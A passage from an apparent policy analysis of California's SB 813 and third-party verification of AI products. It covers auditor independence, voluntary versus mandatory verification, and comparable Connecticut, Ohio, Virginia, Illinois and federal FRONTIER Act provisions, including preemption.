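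### Changing how verifiers are chosen and paid

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping independent auditors but tightening the rules for them. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favorable result. People who moved between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before taking certain roles. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on their clients.

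A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the verification firms and could revoke their accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Those firms still take fees from the companies they audit, so the board oversees client-paid auditing without replacing it.

The paper's many contributors include Weil, Dean Ball and employees of Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though not all of them endorse every claim. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI auditing institute AVERI, which both organizations help fund, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). People with quite different plans for AI oversight helped write a paper that treats dependence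 on client fees as a problem, but several work for organizations that could gain from a larger auditing industry.

Independence does little good if the auditor sees only what the client chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and have secure access to confidential material, such as training records and the internal workings of models. They define four levels of assurance, the two highest of which are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception.

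Even an honest auditor will be ineffective if the law has it examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly privacy committee quotes, also proposes independent evaluation. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. They would publish a review of the report that covered any disagreements and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Developers generally could not restrict what evaluators published, except for confidential information. SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require any audit results to be public.

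Anthropic also proposed government or pooled funding, so evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money. But its framework has each developer engage its own evaluator. Even with pooled funding, Alder might worry about losing assignments if Marlow could still choose it and later drop it. The Gujarat trial changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them.

GovOps probably cannot copy that trial under SB 813, which explicitly lets companies pay their IVOs and provides no pool of money. GovOps has more freedom in setting the criteria for designation, and could require waiting periods before auditors take jobs with former clients or make IVOs agree to have some of their work retested.

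It could also limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client. The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed company as a threat to its auditor's independence if it provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row. To stay below 15%, an IVO would need at least seven clients of similar size. An IVO that specialized in medical apps might find that many, but one that assessed only frontier models would struggle to find enough developers.

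## Whether verification should be voluntary, and which government should run it

Every version of SB 813 made verification voluntary for developers. Now that the bill no longer offers a liability shield, they need another reason to hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

### What could lead a company to hire an IVO

Fathom expects market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance to draw companies into voluntary verification. SB 813 adds little legal clarity, so the incentive would have to come mainly from customers and insurers. Both could accept a report from any competent firm, whether or not GovOps had designated that firm.

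California's government is a large customer for AI. It has launched AskCA, an AI assistant for residents, and its agencies can use Anthropic's Claude tools. StateScoop reports that the state has begun requiring AI vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. SB 813 does not require agencies to accept an IVO's assessment as evidence on those points, but if they did, vendors would have a good reason to pay for one.

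Laws that require audits would create demand for auditors, but not necessarily for IVOs. If California required audits of companion chatbots, for example, a chatbot company could hire any auditor on the AB 1405 registry unless the law called for an IVO. Large buyers may therefore matter more to SB 813 at first, because they can require verification by an IVO without waiting for legislation.

### The argument for making some verification mandatory

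Fathom no longer thinks incentives are enough for the worst risks. It wants mandatory verification for cyberattacks, loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building increasingly capable successors), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It still favors a voluntary system for ordinary injuries and property damage.

The distinction makes economic sense. If Tally, the invented insulin app, causes overdoses, hospitals will stop buying it and patients may sue Marlow. But if an advanced model helps someone release a deadly virus, the damages may far exceed what the developer can pay.

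Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so the company would lose money by adopting it. A voluntary scheme does not solve this problem, and the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer.

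Gillian Hadfield made a different argument for mandatory verification in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The federal government had cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after the model's release. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous. Hadfield wrote that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute, because the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

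The dispute shows why trusted outside testers would be useful, but Anthropic could have hired some without a mandate. The better reason for a mandate is that governments also need information about developers that would never volunteer to be tested.

A mandate for frontier developers would cover too few companies to support many competing verifiers. Fathom concedes that a competitive market of verifiers "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". Part of the original case for private verification therefore does not apply to such a mandate. Hadfield still prefers licensed private verifiers to a larger government testing program, because reliable tests do not exist yet and she expects a market to produce them.

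### What the AI companies want

Anthropic and OpenAI both want binding national rules, but they disagree about how much power the government should have. According to Fathom's comparison, Anthropic would let the government block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, while OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. OpenAI would also have each developer hire its own auditor. A federal body would set the auditing methods but not the level of safety a model must reach.

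The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal body within the Commerce Department. Federal agencies are better placed than most states to handle classified information about weapons, which is a good reason to have them run tests for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI wants the national rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to adopt similar safeguards that Congress can later write into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In an article excerpted in the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly suggested that other states could copy SB 813, creating a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal".

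In the same article, Dean Ball predicted that AI companies would find it easiest to unite behind a federal rule protecting developers from most liability if they followed technical standards. The main federal verification bill does not include such a rule.

### What other governments chose

Virginia and Connecticut have passed laws on IVOs, Ohio legislators have proposed one, and members of Congress have introduced a federal version.

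| | Who approves verifiers | Who must take part | Effect in court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | GovOps | No one | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| **Connecticut Public Act 26-100** | Department of Consumer Protection | No one | Verification can be evidence in some private injury suits | Enacted; pilot begins October 1, 2027 |
| **Ohio HB 628** | Attorney general | No one | Strong presumption against liability | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session |
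| **Virginia HB 797** | No one; the law orders a study | No one | None | Enacted; report due November 1, 2026 |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Commerce Department | The largest frontier developers | No shield for developers; verifiers mostly immune | Pending in a House committee |

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot program, ending on March 31, 2031, with up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes measurable targets and its own definition of acceptable risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This differs from Fathom's description of the pilot, in which the state sets the safety outcomes. Unlike California's March 2025 text, the act requires each proposal to include numbers that the state can check later.

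A verified company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues it over injury or property damage, and only for a risk the state approved the IVO to assess. If Alder had verified Tally's dosing, Marlow could tell a jury about that in an overdose case but not in a case about a battery fire. The evidence is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action.

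Companies lose this benefit if they act recklessly, mislead the IVO or fail to make a correction it requires. Under the act, the whole evidence rule then no longer applies to them. Read literally, this would also remove the limits on when they can use the evidence. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) more sensibly interprets the provision as making the evidence inadmissible.

Connecticut's legislature, like California's, dropped a stronger form of protection. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) shows that a Senate amendment removed a safe harbor program from an earlier bill and added the first version of the pilot. Public Act 26-100 later replaced that version with a similar one.

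Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and the evaluation may cover how many companies took part and whether the IVOs met their targets. Those findings would provide some of the evidence that California's law does not require anyone to collect. But the evaluation is due only 15 months after the pilot begins, which may be too soon to detect any change in injuries.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* is much closer to California's original scheme. The attorney general would license each IVO to verify products for specific risks. If an IVO had verified a company's product for one of those risks, the company would have a rebuttable presumption against liability.

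The presumption is far stronger than the one in California's May 2025 text. To overcome it, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant caused the injury through conduct on a specified list. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, failing to disclose a newly identified risk and failing to make a required correction, but not ordinary carelessness.

Suppose Marlow carelessly releases an update that miscalculates doses, but it has told Alder everything it knew and kept all its promises. An injured patient in Ohio would probably lose a lawsuit against Marlow even after proving that it was careless. The presumption is against liability in general, so it would also cover strict liability claims. It is not limited to developers, so a hospital that used Tally could rely on it too.

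The bill is stricter with verifiers. If a product that an IVO had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, the attorney general would normally have to revoke the IVO's license, but could first give it a chance to fix the problem. An IVO could change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as a House committee proposed it in February, would have added rules on IVOs to the state code under Virginia's information technology agency. Under the final law, in *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission will only study the idea. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk are available and what a scheme would cost. If it recommends a scheme, it must also consider whether the state could license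 verifiers. California will also have to determine whether such indicators are available, but it passed its law before doing so.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This obligation is firmer than anything in SB 813 and resembles the audit requirement that California removed from SB 53. OpenAI supported SB 315 but withdrew its support from another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which proposed a liability safe harbor for developers.

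New York may require audits for a different purpose. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed S 1169, a bill on algorithmic discrimination that would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists national uniformity among the representatives' reasons for writing it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and subjected them to audits by CAISI-licensed IVOs. If an IVO found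 a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it.

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft as a bill. On July 23 they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

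The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two kinds of outside review, which depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- **Large frontier developers** have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety framework.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough.

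Unlike SB 813, the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because an IVO would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic. A very useful model could also pass despite a serious risk.

If the company that supplies Tally's language model counted as very large, its IVO would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

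A developer that does not respond to its IVO's report faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but outside an emergency, the bill does not plainly require it to make the changes the IVO recommends.

The bill also gives IVOs a reason to report problems. An IVO must lose its license if the models it verifies turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. But a licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. California's expert panel had recommended shielding assessors, and the bill would give developers no such protection.

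The bill also defines frontier models by computing power, the kind of threshold that Ball thought would go out of date. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it.

Marlow would be far too small for either kind of review, and the federal bill does not address wrong insulin doses. Even if Congress passed it, most of the products SB 813 covers would still depend on state law.

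### Whether the state schemes conflict

TechNet and other industry groups warn of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The IVO schemes in California, Connecticut, Ohio and Virginia are voluntary, so they would not conflict in the strict sense of making it impossible for a developer to obey them all.

They could still create duplicate work. If Ohio passed HB 628 and Alder wanted recognition in three states, Alder would have to apply separately for a designation from GovOps, approval from Connecticut's consumer protection department and a license from Ohio's attorney general. It would probably pass some of the expense on to Marlow. Small verifiers would find the multiple applications hardest, which could leave developers with fewer verifiers to choose from.

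The same assessment would also have different legal effects in different states. After an overdose, it might defeat the patient's lawsuit in Ohio but would only be evidence for the jury in California or Connecticut. That could make it harder for Marlow to decide whether to pay for verification. But injury law already varies from state to state, and companies that sell nationwide are used to it.

The patchwork complaint is more persuasive for mandatory laws on frontier AI. A developer might have to publish a safety framework for California and undergo a yearly audit for Illinois. But many of these duties are compatible. For example, a company that met the FRONTIER Act's general 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident would also meet SB 53's 15-day deadline.

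States can reduce the duplication by recognizing each other's verifiers. Connecticut's evaluation must include recommendations for legislation on reciprocity with other states where that would be useful. For now, state verification schemes mostly do not conflict, but it is reasonable to worry about paying for the same work several times.

### Whether federal action would displace SB 813

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. The June draft would have preempted state laws related to AI development for three years, according to Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. Republicans were divided, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter".

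The FRONTIER Act is more specific and has no three-year limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification of how they handle those risks, or incident reporting.

SB 813 deals with one of these areas but would probably survive, because it does not require developers to do anything. Its duties fall on GovOps and on organizations that choose to become IVOs. The clause on audits as evidence might pressure developers, as the Business Software Alliance argued, but it would not legally oblige them to act. AB 1405 would probably survive too, because it mainly regulates auditors.

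Illinois's audit requirement is much more exposed, and so are parts of SB 53. The outcome could depend on the word "new", which the federal bill does not define. It might cover only obligations that states create after the bill passes, or any obligation that goes beyond federal law. Any catastrophic risk standards from Newsom's fall 2026 orders could face the same problem.

The bill would leave states free to decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, to regulate companies that use AI, and to protect children from AI-related harm. California could therefore still require an IVO's assessment for state contracts.

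A federal law could also weaken SB 813 without displacing it. The largest developers would need a federally licensed IVO, so California's designation would be worth less to firms that test frontier models, and its scheme would matter mainly for smaller developers and ordinary applications. Having two kinds of "IVO" with different qualifications could also confuse customers.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after SB 813 takes effect. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

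President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported that the Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which could lead to federal lawsuits. Elon Musk's AI company sued over Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department intervened to pause enforcement, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

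An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court or Congress to stop SB 813. The law would be awkward to challenge in court, because a developer that dislikes it can decline to hire an IVO. An auditor that GovOps turned down might have a better claim, but it would probably challenge that decision rather than the whole law.
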